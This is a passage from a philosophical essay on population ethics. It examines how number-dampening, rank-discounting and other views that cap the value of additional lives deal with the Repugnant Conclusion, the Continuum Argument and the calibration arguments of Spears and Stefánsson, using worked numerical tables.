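Giving up replication invariance also has odd results. With b at 1/2, a population with one person at level 1 and one at level 100 is worth 25.5, and a population with one at level 2 and one at level 3 is worth 1.75. With ten copies of each person, the values are about 1.10 and 2.00, so the ranking reverses. Asheim and Zuber think replication invariance may be less appealing when population size varies. Anyone who wants a ceiling would find it hard to disagree, because a ceiling already makes the value of a life depend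 on how many others there are.

They also accept that we can't ignore people whom our choices don't affect. As with the ancient Egyptians, ranking population policies today would require us to know how well dead people lived, and also what policies future generations will adopt. But a large background population is less of a problem here than for number-dampening. Asheim and Zuber show that, even with c at zero, there is a number of excellent lives whose addition to any population is at least as good as adding any larger number of barely good ones, which rules out Repugnant Addition. If 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals live at level zero, they reduce the weights of A and Z by the same factor, so A remains the better addition.

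Asheim and Zuber acknowledge another drawback of absolute rank. A slight gain to one worst-off person can outweigh a large loss to many better-off people if enough others rank in between. If b is 1/2, a gain of a hundredth of a unit outweighs a fall from level 100 to level 50 for a million people when thirteen people rank in between. If b is one ten-billionth below 1, this takes about 223 billion people in between, roughly twice as many as have ever lived. Such a case is therefore unlikely when b is close to 1, but the badly off then have almost no protection against being outnumbered.

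### Why each direction gives up a different principle

When r is one ten-billionth above 1, or b is one ten-billionth below 1, the choice of direction makes practically no difference to the values of A and E. It matters only for A+, the unequal population made by adding 100 trillion people at level 1 to A.

| The line starts with | A | A+ | E | Principle violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the best life | 632 billion | 636 billion | 10.2 billion | Non-Antiegalitarianism |
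| the worst life | 632 billion | 10 billion | 10.2 billion | Mere Addition |

Pivato places both rankings in one family and attributes their difference to how they treat people who never exist. Geometrism gives the same results if we include everyone who could possibly have lived and put those who never did at level zero. Creating someone with a good life then raises one person from zero to a positive level, so Mere Addition follows from the Pareto principle. Asheim and Zuber's ranking includes only people who exist. A newcomer at the bottom, even one at level zero, moves everyone else to a later rank, where they count for less. Adding a life at level zero to a world with one person at level 10 leaves geometrism's value at 10 but lowers Asheim and Zuber's value from 5 to 2.5 when b is 1/2.

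Starting with the worst life is easier to defend, because Mere Addition is the easier of the two principles to give up.

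## What do ceilings imply for small losses of quality and for suffering?

If n people all have the same quality of life w, the simplest forms of number-dampening and both kinds of rank-discounting value the population at w × f(n), where f has a ceiling. An argument that compares only populations in which everyone is equally well off therefore applies to all three views.

Parfit's 2016 paper discusses an argument of this kind, the Continuum Argument. Its main premise is that a large enough gain in numbers can make up for any slight loss in the quality of everyone's life. So some population B is better than population A if B is large enough, even though its members are slightly worse off. Some still larger population C is better than B in the same way, and so on down to Z. Since "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. Unlike Ng's proof, this argument relies on neither Mere Addition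 nor Non-Antiegalitarianism.

The premise is attractive because it's hard to believe that ten billion people at level 100 are better than any number of people at level 99. But Parfit shows that similar steps lead to other conclusions that are just as hard to accept. A continuous series of ancestors connects human beings to the earliest sentient animals. If each small step down this series is an improvement when the numbers grow enough, a vast number of animals with slight pleasures, like those of lizards basking in the sun, would be better than many people living the best human lives. Another series runs through people who each stop developing at a slightly earlier age than the last, and ends with newborn babies who never develop.

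### Where the chain breaks

A ceiling makes the premise false for some populations. Suppose that n people live at level w, and we replace them with a larger population at a slightly lower level v. If f* is the ceiling on f, the new population is always worth less than v × f*. It can therefore be better only if

v/w > f(n)/f*.

Once f(n) has reached 99 per cent of its ceiling, no increase in numbers can make up for a loss of 1 per cent or more in quality. The exponential form, 1 − exp(−n/s), reaches 99 per cent when n is about 4.6 times s, or about 46 billion people if s is 10 billion.

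The next table shows a chain that starts with A. Each step doubles the population and reduces everyone's quality of life by 1 per cent.

| Population | Quality level | Value if s is 10 billion | Value if s is 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 | 63.2 | 9.5 |
| 20 billion | 99 | 85.6 | 17.9 |
| 40 billion | 98.0 | 96.2 | 32.3 |
| 80 billion | 97.0 | 97.0 | 53.4 |
| 160 billion | 96.1 | 96.1 | 76.7 |
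| 320 billion | 95.1 | 95.1 | 91.2 |
| 640 billion | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| 1.28 trillion | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.2 |

With s at 10 billion, the value rises for three steps and falls at every later one. Adding more people at the fourth step wouldn't prevent the fall, because no population at level 96.1 can be worth more than 96.1. With s at 100 billion, the value starts falling three steps later.

Where the break occurs therefore depends on how close the population already is to the ceiling, whereas a critical level puts it at one fixed quality level. Transforming quality with a function g changes only the size of the loss, since the condition for extra people to make up for it becomes g(v)/g(w) > f(n)/f*. If g is the square root, a 1 per cent loss of quality lowers g by only about half a per cent, so extra people can make up for it until f reaches about 99.5 per cent of its ceiling.

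For very large populations, the ceiling has a result that is hard to accept. If s is 10 billion, 100 billion people at level 100 are better than any number of people at level 99.99, even though nobody could notice the difference between two such lives.

### Superiority between neighbours

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) prove in *Value Superiority* that no complete and transitive ranking, whatever function it uses, can place A above Z while accepting every small step. They call one type of object weakly superior to another if some number of the first is better than any number of the second, and strongly superior if even one of the first is better than any number of the second. In population ethics, the objects are lives at particular quality levels.

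Their theorem assumes that "is at least as good as" is transitive and that any two objects can be compared by it. Under these assumptions, any finite sequence whose first object is weakly superior to its last contains at least one object that is weakly superior to the next one.

Suppose that m lives at level 100 are better than any number of lives at level 1. If lives at level 100 are not weakly superior to lives at level 99, then some number of lives at level 99 is at least as good as the m lives at level 100. By transitivity, that number of lives at level 99 is better than any number at level 1, so lives at level 99 are weakly superior to lives at level 1. We can repeat the argument with levels 99, 98 and 1, and so on down the scale. Either we find a level at which lives are weakly superior to lives one level below, or we reach level 2, where lives are then weakly superior to lives at level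 1.

The theorem guarantees only one such pair, but multiplying quality by a function with a ceiling makes every level weakly superior to every lower one. For any level w and lower level v, we only need to choose n large enough that f(n)/f* is at least v/w.

Strong superiority, by contrast, can hold between the first and last types of object in a sequence without holding between any neighbouring types. In an example from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, the first object of each of three types is worth 5, 3 and 2 respectively, and each further object of the same type adds half as much as the one before. The ceilings are therefore 10, 6 and 4. One object of the first type is better than any number of the third, since those never add up to more than 4. But three objects of the second type are together worth 5.25, which is more than one of the first, and three of the third are together worth 3.5, which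 is more than one of the second.

This is possible only because the value an object adds depends on what is already there. Weak Independence rules out such dependence by requiring that if x is at least as good as y, replacing y with x in any larger whole gives a result at least as good. The ceilings in the example violate this condition. Two objects worth 2 are together as good as one worth 3, so replacing each of two objects worth 3 with two objects worth 2 should not make things worse. But the replacement lowers the total value from 4.5 to 3.75.

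Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves that if a ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies Weak Independence, weak superiority always implies strong superiority. Anyone who accepts such a ranking and thinks that enough excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones must also think that a single excellent life is better than any number of barely good ones. Somewhere between excellent and barely good, a single life must also be better than any number of lives that are only slightly worse. This is a good reason to let the value of a life depend on how many others there are, since a ceiling can rank A above every Z without ranking a single excellent life above every Z.

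### Accepting the break, or calling it vague

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz offer two interpretations of their theorem. One is that a series of slight worsenings never leads to anything radically worse, so claims of superiority are mistaken. The other is that something can be weakly superior to something else while being only slightly better. In their earlier paper *Millian Superiorities* (2005), they said they couldn't agree on which interpretation was right.

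The second fits ceilings well. In the table, moving from 80 billion people at level 97.0 to 160 billion at level 96.1 lowers the value by less than one point. No number of people at the lower level can make up for this small loss of quality, because extra people can add almost nothing. The remaining steps down to Z are just as gradual. A defender of ceilings can therefore accept the break without claiming that neighbouring lives differ radically. This seems the best reply to the Continuum Argument, although it requires us to believe that extra lives add almost nothing once the population is large.

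Another reply is that it's vague where the chain breaks. *Population Ethics and Indeterminacy*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog that draws on work by the philosopher Teru Thomas, considers a chain in which each population is 100 times larger than the last and has 99.9 per cent of its quality of life. Plucking someone's hairs one at a time eventually makes them bald, though no single hair seems to make the difference. Similarly, each claim that the next population is better might be only 99 per cent determinately true. If only one claim were like this, the Repugnant Conclusion might still be 99 per cent determinately true. But if very many were, the post suggests, no plausible principle of transitivity would make the conclusion true to any significant degree.

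The philosopher Simon Knutsson has examined whether arguments of this kind are valid if truth comes in degrees. He finds that almost all the forms of transitivity that would make them valid seem intuitively problematic, though a few moderately strong forms might be acceptable. The blog post itself is more doubtful, and questions whether calling every step 99 per cent true is much less implausible than calling one of them false. If vagueness is only ignorance of where a sharp boundary lies, as some philosophers believe, one of the steps is simply false.

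Vagueness helps even less with the exponential form. Getting from level 100 to level 1 takes about 4,600 of the post's steps. The value of s can be vague, but it can't exceed about 995 billion if A is to be better than every population at level 1. After two steps the chain has 100 trillion people, and f is flat for every permitted value of s, so each step from the third onwards makes the outcome determinately worse. Only the first two steps can be vague, so the claim that every step is almost true needs another basis.

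### Undiminished value and imprecise comparisons

Parfit prefers what he calls the Imprecise Lexical View to ceilings. On this view, every life worth living makes the world better, and the combined goodness of such lives has no upper limit. But if enough people have lives of some high quality, their existence is better than that of any number of people whose lives are in certain ways much less good.

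No single number can measure goodness on this view, because the number for the poorer lives would have to increase without limit yet stay below the number for the excellent ones. Parfit responds that goodness doesn't correspond to positions on a scale. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report a related result by the philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen. If real numbers represent a ranking on which one kind of object is weakly superior to another, the numbers for larger and larger collections of the inferior kind must have an upper limit. A lexical ranking and a ceiling may therefore order the same populations in the same way. With a ceiling, the limit means that extra lives add less value, whereas with a lexical ranking it is only a feature of the numbers.

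Parfit also denies that we can always rank two populations precisely. Suppose being a fairly successful writer would be no worse for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor would be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Being the less successful writer would still be worse than being the more successful one, so "not worse than" is not transitive when comparisons are imprecise. Parfit calls options like the writing and medical careers imprecisely equally good, and he thinks they would remain so even if we knew all the facts.

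Parfit applies this to the Continuum Argument. A larger population with a slightly lower quality of life is not better than the original, but it need not be worse, since the two may be imprecisely equally good. Imprecise equality isn't transitive, so A can still be better than Z. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's theorem has a version for incomplete rankings, which shows that if some number of lives at the top level is so good that no number at the bottom level is better, the same must be true of some pair of neighbouring levels. Parfit can accept this because he already rejects the Continuum Argument's premise. Imprecision lets him reject it without claiming, as a ceiling requires, that 80 billion people at level 97.0 are better than any number at level 96.1. Cato's result may not apply to his view either, because its proof assumes a complete ranking.

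Parfit considers an argument that is harder to answer because it supports each step instead of assuming it. Population A has N people at level 100. Raised A Plus has N people at level 101 and a million times as many at level 95. B has as many people as Raised A Plus, all at level 99. Parfit accepts that Raised A Plus is better than A. To avoid concluding that B is better than A, he suggests that B and Raised A Plus are imprecisely equally good, because the best lives are slightly worse in B. He admits that this isn't plausible in itself, but finds it less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

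In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022), Arrhenius replies that this case may not involve a conflict of values. Moving from Raised A Plus to B lowers the quality of the best lives by two units but raises the quality of a million times as many lives by four. The best things in life could become better for all those people. Or they could be the same in both populations, with the pains merely distributed more equally in B. If so, no other value would conflict with equality and total welfare.

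Arrhenius also argues that imprecision shouldn't be "greedy", that is, it shouldn't spread far beyond the cases where a comparison seems difficult. It may be unclear whether a slight loss to one very well-off person matters more than an equal gain to one badly off person. But if enough badly off people each gain at least as much as the well-off person loses, the change should clearly be an improvement. Repeating such changes leads from Raised A Plus to B.

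The most damaging objection concerns the lives in Z. Parfit's appeal to quality works best when these lives are drab, lacking art, science and deep love. But Arrhenius describes a person who has sixty splendid years, with all the best things found in A, followed by twenty years of horrible suffering. That life might be only barely worth living. Parfit calls a population of such lives Roller-Coaster Z and leaves it aside. If we accept that some Roller-Coaster Z is better than A, we can imagine an equally large population of drab lives in which everyone is slightly better off than in Roller-Coaster Z. This drab population is surely better than Roller-Coaster Z, so by transitivity it is also better than A.

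A ceiling doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on each life's quality level. Parfit's view would therefore need a further reason to reject Roller-Coaster Z before it could replace ceilings.

The lexical view also violates Non-Antiegalitarianism. Parfit compares two populations of equal size. In the first, N people are at level 200 and a million times as many are at level 1. In the second, everyone is at level 2. The second has much more total welfare and is perfectly equal, but he considers it worse because all the best things in life have disappeared. He allows that we might still have a duty to bring about the second population, even though this would make the world worse. This violation is easier to accept than geometrism's preference for unequal populations, since it occurs only when the loss of quality is very great.

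### A ceiling on suffering

Parfit objects that suffering never matters less because there is more of it. A defender of ceilings must then apply the ceiling either to both good and bad lives or only to good ones. Parfit thinks neither option is plausible.

Suppose first that the same ceiling applies to bad lives. Under number-dampening with s at 10 billion, 100 billion people at level −100 have a value of about −99.995. Creating another 100 billion people in the same torment lowers the value by less than 0.005. The problem of small differences also arises for bad lives. Any number of people at level −99.99 would be better than the original 100 billion at −100, so an unnoticeable reduction in suffering would make up for creating any number of further victims.

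The best reply is that the ceiling changes only comparisons between populations of different sizes. If the number of people is fixed, relieving one victim counts for as much relative to other benefits as it does on the total view. In a mostly happy population, each further victim also counts about as much as the one before. If 100 billion people live at level 100, adding a thousand people at level −100 lowers the average by about two millionths of a unit, and adding a second thousand lowers it by almost exactly as much.

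This reply confines the problem to worlds where most lives are already terrible, but doesn't solve it there. If 100 billion people are in torment, preventing the creation of 100 billion more such lives should matter enormously, but number-dampening implies that it hardly matters.

### A ceiling on goodness alone

The other option is to count all suffering in full and put a ceiling only on the value of good lives. To compare the two, we can multiply the exponential form by s, so that the first good lives count almost in full. With s at 10 billion, good lives at level 100 are then worth at most one trillion together, while every life at level −100 subtracts 100. If a share p of the population lives at level −100 and everyone else at level 100, the bad lives outweigh the good ones once the population exceeds about

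10 billion/p.

If one person in 10,000 has a terrible life, any population above 100 trillion is worse than no population at all. If the proportion is one in ten billion, the limit is 10²⁰ people. Adding more excellent lives can't help, because their value has reached its ceiling. Knutsson calls this structure weak lexicality of bads over goods, meaning that some amount of a bad thing outweighs any amount of a good thing.

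Adding people can make the world worse long before its total value becomes negative. Once 230 billion people have lived at level 100, ten billion more lives at that level add only about 65 points of value. If the addition also includes one person at level −100, it makes the world worse overall.

Parfit drew a similar consequence in *Reasons and Persons* from a view that limits the value of good lives in any period but not the badness of suffering. He imagined an enormous number of future people, nearly all of whom have a much higher quality of life than most people today. One in every ten billion has a disease that makes his life worse than nothing. The view implies that these people's existence would be very bad if they all lived in the same century, but very good if only ten billion of them lived in each century. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion, because both outcomes contain the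 same numbers of people with the same quality of life.

The discount functions discussed so far count everyone who ever lives, so it makes no difference whether people all live at the same time or are spread over many centuries. That removes the contrast Parfit found absurd. But if only goodness has a ceiling, both outcomes are bad when the population is large enough, including the one spread over centuries, which had seemed good.

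Putting a ceiling on badness as well doesn't always prevent this. The next table shows what happens as a population grows if one person in 10,000 is at level −100 and everyone else is at level 100. In each case, the discount is as gradual as one with an s of 10 billion.

| Ranking | Value as the population grows |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on good lives only | Negative above about 100 trillion people |
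| Rank-discounting from the worst life | Negative above about 69 trillion people |
| Geometrism | Falls towards zero |
| Number-dampening | Rises towards 99.98 |

When the line starts with the worst life, the victims take the first places, and about 6.9 billion of them would receive half of all the weight. Geometrism puts good and bad lives in separate lines, which have equally large ceilings here. If the victims were at level −101 instead, the value it assigns would become negative above about 460 trillion people. Number-dampening avoids the problem because the average stays high however large the population is.

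Someone who wants a ceiling only on goodness could reply that a small share of an enormous population is still an enormous number of people. If one person in 10,000 lives in torment in a population of 100 trillion, that is ten billion people, and it isn't absurd to think that no amount of happiness for others could make up for their suffering. Knutsson notes that some people find it plausible that nothing can counterbalance enough torture.

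This is a strong reply for lives of torment, but the formula applies equally to lives that are only just worse than nothing. A hundred trillion people at level −0.01 would also outweigh any number of people with excellent lives. We could avoid this by putting a ceiling on the total badness of mildly bad lives but not of terrible ones. But the Continuum Argument would then apply to suffering, since enough lives just below the boundary would be worse than any number of lives just above it.

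## What fixes the shape and strength of the discount?

A discount function needs a ceiling to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without a critical level, but many functions have a ceiling. Sider pointed out that many functions would serve his purpose, and that even within geometrism each value of r gives a different ranking.

The choice of discount can change which population is better. In the exponential form of number-dampening, f(n) = 1 − exp(−n/s), population A is better than any number of people at level 1 if s is 10 billion, but not if s is 10 trillion. We have to choose a formula, a value for s, what to count, and a scale for measuring quality.

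### People, centuries or years

We could apply the discount to each century separately and add up the results, instead of applying it once to everyone who ever lives. This would suit Hurka's comparison with endangered species. But the total could then grow without limit as centuries are added. If s is 10 billion and A lives within one century, A is worth 63.2. Ten billion people at level 1 are worth 0.632 in each century, so 101 centuries of them are better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion with Z spread out over time.

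Counting years of life instead of people leads to a different problem. Suppose ten billion people live for 80 years at 1.25 units of welfare a year, giving each a quality level of 100. Each then gains 20 more years at 1 unit a year, raising everyone to level 120. But average welfare per year falls from 1.25 to 1.2, so if f is already flat, the formula ranks the change as a loss. That violates the Pareto principle, since everyone is better off.

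Counting each person once, whenever they live, avoids both problems. It doesn't settle whether animals count. That question can matter more than the value of s when background populations are as large as those Tarsney and Thomas considered.

### The scale of quality

Multiplying every quality level by ten doesn't affect the comparison between A and Z, because both gain by the same factor. A function g that stretches or compresses the scale unevenly can change the result. The next table uses number-dampening with s set to 10 trillion and compares A with a population at level 1.

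| Value of a life at level w | Value of a life in Z, compared with one in A | People Z must exceed to be better than A |
|---|---|---|
| √w | 10 per cent | about 100 billion |
| w | 1 per cent | 1.05 trillion |
| w² | 0.01 per cent | no number is enough |

Squaring favours A, but it violates Non-Antiegalitarianism. To satisfy that principle, g must not curve upwards. If g also gives no value to a life at level zero, a life at level 1 is worth at least a hundredth as much as one at level 100. A concern for equality can therefore only favour Z, and anyone who wants A to be better has to rely on the ceiling, and so on the value of s.

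### A happy professor

Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, try to fix the strength of the discount by starting with a familiar life, that of a happy professor in a rich country today, instead of an unimaginably large population. They expect readers to agree that history would not have been better without this person, if everyone else's life had been the same. They also expect readers to keep this judgement if the future turns out to contain an enormous number of people who live much better than the professor does. The argument relies on that conditional judgement and doesn't predict such a future.

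This is a very weak instance of Mere Addition, since it concerns one excellent life rather than every life above zero. To see what it implies, Spears and Stefánsson assume the following population, with levels on a separate scale where the professor is at 2.

| Group | People | Quality level |
|---|---|---|
| Past people | 120 billion | 1 |
| People with excellent lives by today's standards | 1 billion | 2 |
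| People in the wonderful future | 1 trillion | 10 |

The average is about 9.03. If s were 10 billion, f would be flat at this size, and a new life would have to be above about 9.03 to improve the world. Adding the professor, or even someone four times as well off, would make the world worse.

The professor's addition avoids making the world worse only if the level that a new life must reach falls to 2, about 22 per cent of the average. This requires f still to be growing by at least 0.78 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in population. Spears and Stefánsson calculate that s must then be at least 2.346 trillion, about twice the number of people who ever live in their scenario.

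They make the same calculation for rank-discounting that starts with the worst life and multiplies the weight by b at each rank. The professor ranks above the past people, whose weights don't change, and pushes the trillion future people down one rank. The future people's loss is no greater than the professor's contribution if

10 × (1 − b^(10¹²)) ≤ 2.

So b^(10¹²) must be at least 0.8, and b must be at least 0.999999999999777.

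Spears and Stefánsson then return to A and ask how many people, each with 1 per cent of the welfare of A's members, would make a better population. The total view requires more than 1 trillion. With the smallest permitted values of s and b, number-dampening requires 1.30 trillion and rank-discounting 1.13 trillion. (One sentence in the paper has the rank-discounted view favouring the small population here, but the next makes clear that it favours the large one.) Higher values of s or b would bring both numbers closer to a trillion.

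Neither ranking implies the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit defined it, but Spears and Stefánsson argue that anyone repelled by how the total view ranks A should be repelled by these rankings too. With the exponential form, s must be at most about 995 billion to ensure that no population at level 1 is better than A, but at least 2.35 trillion to satisfy the judgement about the professor, so no value of s does both.

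The argument follows a theorem about risk by the economist Matthew Rabin. If someone who maximises expected utility always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum at all. This is because a utility curve that bends noticeably over small amounts must bend implausibly fast over large ones. Spears and Stefánsson conclude that, in the same way, a function that discounts enough to protect A will give surprisingly little weight to good lives in a vast, flourishing future.

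### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The paper goes no lower than 1 per cent of A's welfare, but its values of s and b also determine a level below which no number of people can be better than A. A further calculation puts this level at about 1/235 of A's welfare for number-dampening and 1/449 for rank-discounting, or levels 0.43 and 0.22 if A is at level 100. Under number-dampening, 1.30 trillion lives at level 1 are better than A, but no number of lives at level 0.4 is. Whether the calibrated rankings can place Z above A depends on how low "barely worth living" is, and Parfit's description of muzak and potatoes doesn't specify whether such a life is a hundredth or a thousandth as good as an excellent one.

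The discount also depends on the assumed future. The results below come from repeating the calculation for futures that the paper doesn't consider, again using the smallest permitted values of s and b.

| Future population | People at 1 per cent of A's welfare who are better than A: number-dampening | The same: rank-discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion at level 10 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
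| 1 trillion at level 3 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 1 trillion at level 10 | 1.30 trillion | 1.13 trillion |
| 10 trillion at level 10 | 1.02 trillion | 1.01 trillion |

If the future is smaller, or only 1.5 times as good as the professor's life, the discount can be strong enough to protect A. This doesn't refute the argument, since a person who welcomes the professor in the first two futures will probably do so in the other two. But it shows where a defender of discounting could resist, by saying that our intuition about the professor comes from a world in which such lives are unusually good and need not hold in a world where a trillion people live five times as well. I find this hard to accept, because the professor's life is just as good in either world and harms nobody.

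Spears and Stefánsson use only the exponential form for number-dampening. Another simple function with a ceiling is

f(n) = n/(n + s),

which reaches half its limit when the population equals s and then approaches the limit more slowly than the exponential does. With s left at 2.346 trillion, Z needs about 1.73 trillion people at level 1 to be better than A. But this isn't a fair comparison, because s plays a different part in each formula, and with that value the second formula would count the professor's addition as a loss. It needs its own calibration, which gives an s of about 3.94 trillion. The next table compares four forms, each of which accepts the professor in the future that Spears and Stefánsson assume.

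| f(n) | People at level 1 who are better than A | Level below which no number is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−n/s), with s at 2.35 trillion | 1.30 trillion | 0.43 |
| n/(n + s), with s at 3.94 trillion | 1.34 trillion | 0.25 |
| n^0.78 | 3.7 trillion | none |
| n^0.78 up to 1.2 trillion people, then flat | no number is enough | 2.4 |

The third form has no ceiling, so it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Yet at level 1 it requires almost three times as many people as the exponential does. Whether a form has a ceiling matters when Z can be as large as we like, but we can infer little from it about comparisons between populations of any particular size.

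The fourth form satisfies both judgements, since adding the professor counts as a gain and A is better than every population at level 1. So not every bounded function has the conflict that Spears and Stefánsson found. But the fourth form satisfies both only because its curve goes flat just after the population size they assumed. At 1.3 trillion people, adding the professor would count as a loss.

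Applying the judgement to a range of population sizes rules out this kind of evasion. If everyone else lives at level 10, and adding the professor at level 2 never makes a population of up to 3.2 trillion people worse, then f must grow by at least 0.8 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in population over the whole range. Between 10 billion and 3.2 trillion people, f must therefore rise by a factor of at least 320^0.8, or slightly more than 100. So 3.2 trillion people with 1 per cent of A's welfare are better than A, whatever formula f follows. This strengthens the original objection to number-dampening, because it no longer depends on the exponential form.

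Geometrism escapes the argument because it satisfies Mere Addition and implies that adding the professor is always an improvement. Spears and Stefánsson leave it aside because it violates Non-Antiegalitarianism and, as far as they know, nobody defends it as the true ranking. But fairness limits its discount in much the same way. Suppose nobody's welfare may count for more than twice as much as anyone else's in their population of 1.121 trillion. Then r can exceed 1 by at most about 6 × 10⁻¹³, and about 1.55 trillion people at level 1 are better than A.

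Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge that one could avoid the problem by capping how much value one person's welfare can have. If the lives in the wonderful future could count for at most 3 when the professor's counts for 2, the calculation would resemble the one for a future at level 3, and A could not be outweighed by people whose lives count for 1 per cent as much. But even enormous gains to people who are already very well off would then add almost nothing. They think many will find this unattractive, though some may accept it and others may find it plausible in its own right. It is perhaps the least objectionable reply for someone who already gives priority to the worse off. However, the cap has to be so low that an unimaginably good life counts for little more than a professor's, and wanting to protect A is a weak reason to believe that.

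### Adding people to those who already exist

A second objection applies whatever s we choose. Spears and Budolfson (2019), in *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion*, argue that the usual definition of the Repugnant Conclusion is too narrow. The definition treats A and Z as if each contained everyone who ever lives, but every actual choice adds people to a population that includes at least the dead. So they widen it to include what Tarsney and Thomas call Repugnant Addition, where adding enough barely good lives to some background population is better than adding the excellent ones.

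Their main theorem covers rankings that satisfy an axiom they call Aggregation, which resembles the limit property. Under Aggregation, once enough people live at one level, the population is about as good as if everyone did. The average view, the total view and number-dampening all satisfy it. Suppose so many people live below zero that adding A's excellent lives still leaves the population as bad as one in which everyone is below zero. If we add barely good lives instead, enough of them will make up nearly the whole population, which is then about as good as one in which everyone is barely above zero. Any ranking that places an equal population above zero over one below zero must therefore rank adding the barely good lives above adding the excellent ones.

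The same reasoning allows some of the added people to live in torment. Suppose there are already 6.6 × 10¹⁷ animals with an average welfare of zero, and s is 10 billion. Adding a billion people at level −100 and slightly more than 1.1 trillion at level 1 is then better than adding A. Gustaf Arrhenius named the version without a background population the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers consider it worse than the Repugnant Conclusion.

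Rank-discounting from the worst life violates Aggregation, because a few badly off people keep their weight however many others there are. Spears and Budolfson give a different example against rank-discounting. Suppose b is 1/2 and one person exists at level 1,000. Adding one person at level 1 gives a value of 250.5, while adding ten people at level 100 gives only about 100.4, so on this view it is better to add one barely good life than ten excellent ones. This is consistent with Asheim and Zuber's guarantee, which concerns larger numbers of barely good lives.

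Spears and Budolfson consider it even more repugnant to choose worse lives when there are also fewer of them. But the example differs from the original problem, in which quantity makes up for lost quality. Here the formula ranks adding nobody highest, since that keeps the value at 500, and it ranks adding one newcomer above adding ten because each newcomer pushes the first person down a rank. The formula's fault is that it violates Mere Addition, which Asheim and Zuber already admit.

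A related example does bear on the choice between the two rankings. Suppose 19 people live at level 1 and one lives at level 1,000, for an average of about 51. Adding someone at level 100 raises both the total and the average and harms nobody. Number-dampening always ranks this as an improvement. Rank-discounting with b at 1/2 ranks it as a loss because the newcomer halves the weight of the person at 1,000, and it would remain a loss even if everyone else gained a tiny amount.

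Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again to cover every ranking they consider, including those that depend only on the worst off. The wider definition lets very small benefits to existing people take the place of barely good lives. Since no ranking then avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, they conclude that avoiding it can't help us choose between rankings. The published version of the argument, *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021), likewise describes excluding unaffected people as inessential to whatever is repugnant.

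The first widening seems right to me. If it is repugnant to prefer a trillion drab lives to ten billion excellent ones, the existence of some animals long ago shouldn't make the preference acceptable. The last widening goes too far. A tiny benefit to each of very many people may well not justify a great loss to a few, but someone can worry about creating drab lives without having a view about that. Even on the narrower reading, there is much less reason to choose s carefully, since a large enough background population near zero makes the value of s almost irrelevant.

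### A different shape altogether

Perhaps the trouble lies in the kind of function. Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, constructs a ranking that avoids both of those conclusions and still satisfies the Pareto principle. It also never counts a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as bad. In a simple case, the value of a population with total welfare T is

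V = F(T) + G,

where F increases with T but has a ceiling, and G is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare. To find a geometric mean, we multiply the n quality levels together and take the nth root. If anyone is at or below zero, Sakamoto sets G at zero.

Suppose F(T) is T/(T + 1 trillion) when T is positive. A is then worth 0.5 + 100 = 100.5. Z at level 1 is worth less than 2, because F stays below 1 and G is 1. Adding worthwhile lives to any population is never worse than adding lives below zero, because worthwhile lives raise the total, while lives below zero lower it and remove G.

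The problem appears when we add a single person at level zero to A. G falls from 100 to zero, and A's value falls from 100.5 to 0.5. A population of one person at level 1 would then be better than A, as would slightly more than a trillion people at level 1, or enough people at any other positive level. The view therefore ranks some Z above A as soon as A contains one neutral life. If the extra person were at a millionth of a unit instead of zero, G would stay almost exactly at 100. Nobody could tell these two lives apart, yet only the one at level zero removes almost all the value of a population of ten billion.

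Sakamoto describes a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people that one such life would ruin, and calls results of this kind unacceptable. He also proves that the fault isn't unique to his formula. Suppose that large enough gains to the others can always make up for adding a person at level zero to a population of good lives. Suppose too that the ranking avoids the Sadistic Conclusion and doesn't jump when welfare changes slightly. The last two conditions imply that once a population contains one life at zero, adding more makes no difference.

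The proof then resembles Ng's. We take any population of excellent lives, add a person at zero and raise the others until the result is at least as good as before. Next we add as many more people at zero as we like, which doesn't change the population's value, and share the welfare out equally, which doesn't make it worse. Everyone now lives just above zero, and the population is at least as good as the one we began with. A slight gain for everyone makes it better than the original, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

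Sakamoto offers a second ranking that allows jumps. It compares the badness of the lives below zero first, and uses number-dampening on the good lives only to break ties. No gain to happy people can then offset adding one person whose life is slightly below zero. These two rankings avoid both conclusions, but in each of them one life at or just below zero can outweigh everything good in all the others.

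### What could settle the question?

Axioms can narrow the choice of formula. Asheim and Zuber's seven axioms force the weights in rank-discounting to be geometric but allow any b between 0 and 1. For number-dampening, the theorem of Bossert and colleagues requires only that f has some ceiling.

General principles don't settle the exact numbers in the discount. Suppose we require that the better of two perfectly equal populations stays better when we replace every person in both with the same number of copies. If value is quality multiplied by f(n), the only increasing functions that satisfy this are powers of n, such as n^0.78, which have no ceiling. The only other possibility is a constant f, which gives the average view. Any other f with a ceiling therefore singles out some population size at which extra lives begin to count for noticeably less. It's hard to imagine an axiom that would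 tell us whether that size should be ten billion people or ten trillion, since neither welfare nor equality involves such a number.

Intuitions about particular cases do involve numbers, and one could try to survey them, but respondents would have to make fine distinctions. If s is 1 trillion, A is better than 5 trillion people at level 1. If s is 2.35 trillion, 1.31 trillion such people are already better than A. To tell these values of s apart, respondents would have to judge 5 trillion drab lives differently from 1.31 trillion, and Huemer's doubts about large numbers apply to such judgments. Budolfson and Spears note that the philosophers John Broome and Torbjörn Tännsjö share such doubts.

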